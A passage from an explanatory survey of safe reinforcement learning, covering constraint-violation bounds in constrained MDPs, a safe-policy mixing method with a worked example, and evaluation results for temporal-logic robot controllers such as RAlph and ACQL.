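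An agent that learns in the real world can do harm before training ends, so the theory also bounds how far its policies exceed the limit during training. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that the total excess, in which safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones, grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves a similar result for an agent that must also learn the limit and starts by assuming a loose one so that it learns faster.

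Using a policy that meets the limit in every episode requires starting with one that the designer already knows to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) runs this policy until the agent has enough data to show that others are safe too. With high probability, every policy the agent uses meets the limit. Individual runs can still fail, because the limit applies to each policy's expected cost.

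The method that Zuo and Stradi build on tries new policies sooner, by mixing them with the safe one. If the safe policy fails with probability at most b, and the new one with probability at most w, the agent uses the safe policy with probability

(w − Δ) / (w − b)

whenever w is above Δ. Suppose Δ = 0.02 and b = 0.01. An agent that knows nothing about a new policy has to assume w = 1, so it can try the policy in only 1% of episodes. Once the data reduce w to 0.05, it can use the policy in 25% of episodes, and once w reaches 0.02, in all of them.

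A safe policy close to the limit leaves little room for such trials. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore first looks for a policy with a larger margin. Let d be the margin of the known policy and ρ the largest margin that any policy can achieve. The search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that keeps every episode within the limit can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case.

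This makes strict limits harder to learn under. Neither margin can exceed Δ, so 1/(dρ) is at least 1/Δ². That lower bound is 10,000 for Δ = 0.01 and a million for Δ = 0.001.

### Learning temporal-logic tasks

Testing a learned policy over more runs gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate. In 2020, Brázdil and colleagues tested their learning planner RAlph over 1,000 episodes per problem. In a small maze with a failure limit of 10%, it failed in 9.4% of episodes. A policy with a true failure rate of 10% would have a measured rate that low about 28% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that RAlph stays within the limit. In a simulated gamble with a limit of 5%, RAlph failed in 3.5% of episodes. A rate that low would occur less than 2% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

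In the same study as the robot arm, Manganaris and colleagues also used five LTL tasks and three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. They trained five policies for each task on each robot and tested each policy in 16 episodes. Their method, ACQL, tracks progress with an automaton. It also learns a separate estimate of the lowest safety level that will follow each action, and rules out actions for which this estimate is negative. The table gives the share of episodes that satisfied the formula in the three tasks with a region to avoid.

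| Task | Point | Quadcopter | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, always avoid the region | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Avoid the region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Keep visiting two goals, always avoid the region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

For the endless task, an episode counted as a success if the robot completed at least one loop and never entered the region. Two earlier methods never exceeded a 15% success rate on any of these tasks. But ACQL has no permitted failure probability, so we can't judge whether a 15% failure rate is acceptable or trade it against cost. The failures also include episodes in which the robot stayed safe but did not reach its goals.

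The 60% in the second row is an average over five policies that differ greatly. The standard deviation across them is 54.8 percentage points, which is possible only if three succeeded in every episode and two in none. Testing one trained policy therefore reveals little about the next one from the same program, so engineers should test the policy they will use.

Some methods try to rule out violations. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) requires an agent to satisfy an STL formula in every learning episode, even when it must visit moving targets whose paths it does not know. The agent must know upper bounds on the disturbances to its own motion and on the targets' control inputs. If a disturbance such as a gust of wind exceeds its bound, the guarantee no longer applies, and the method does not give a probability of failure.
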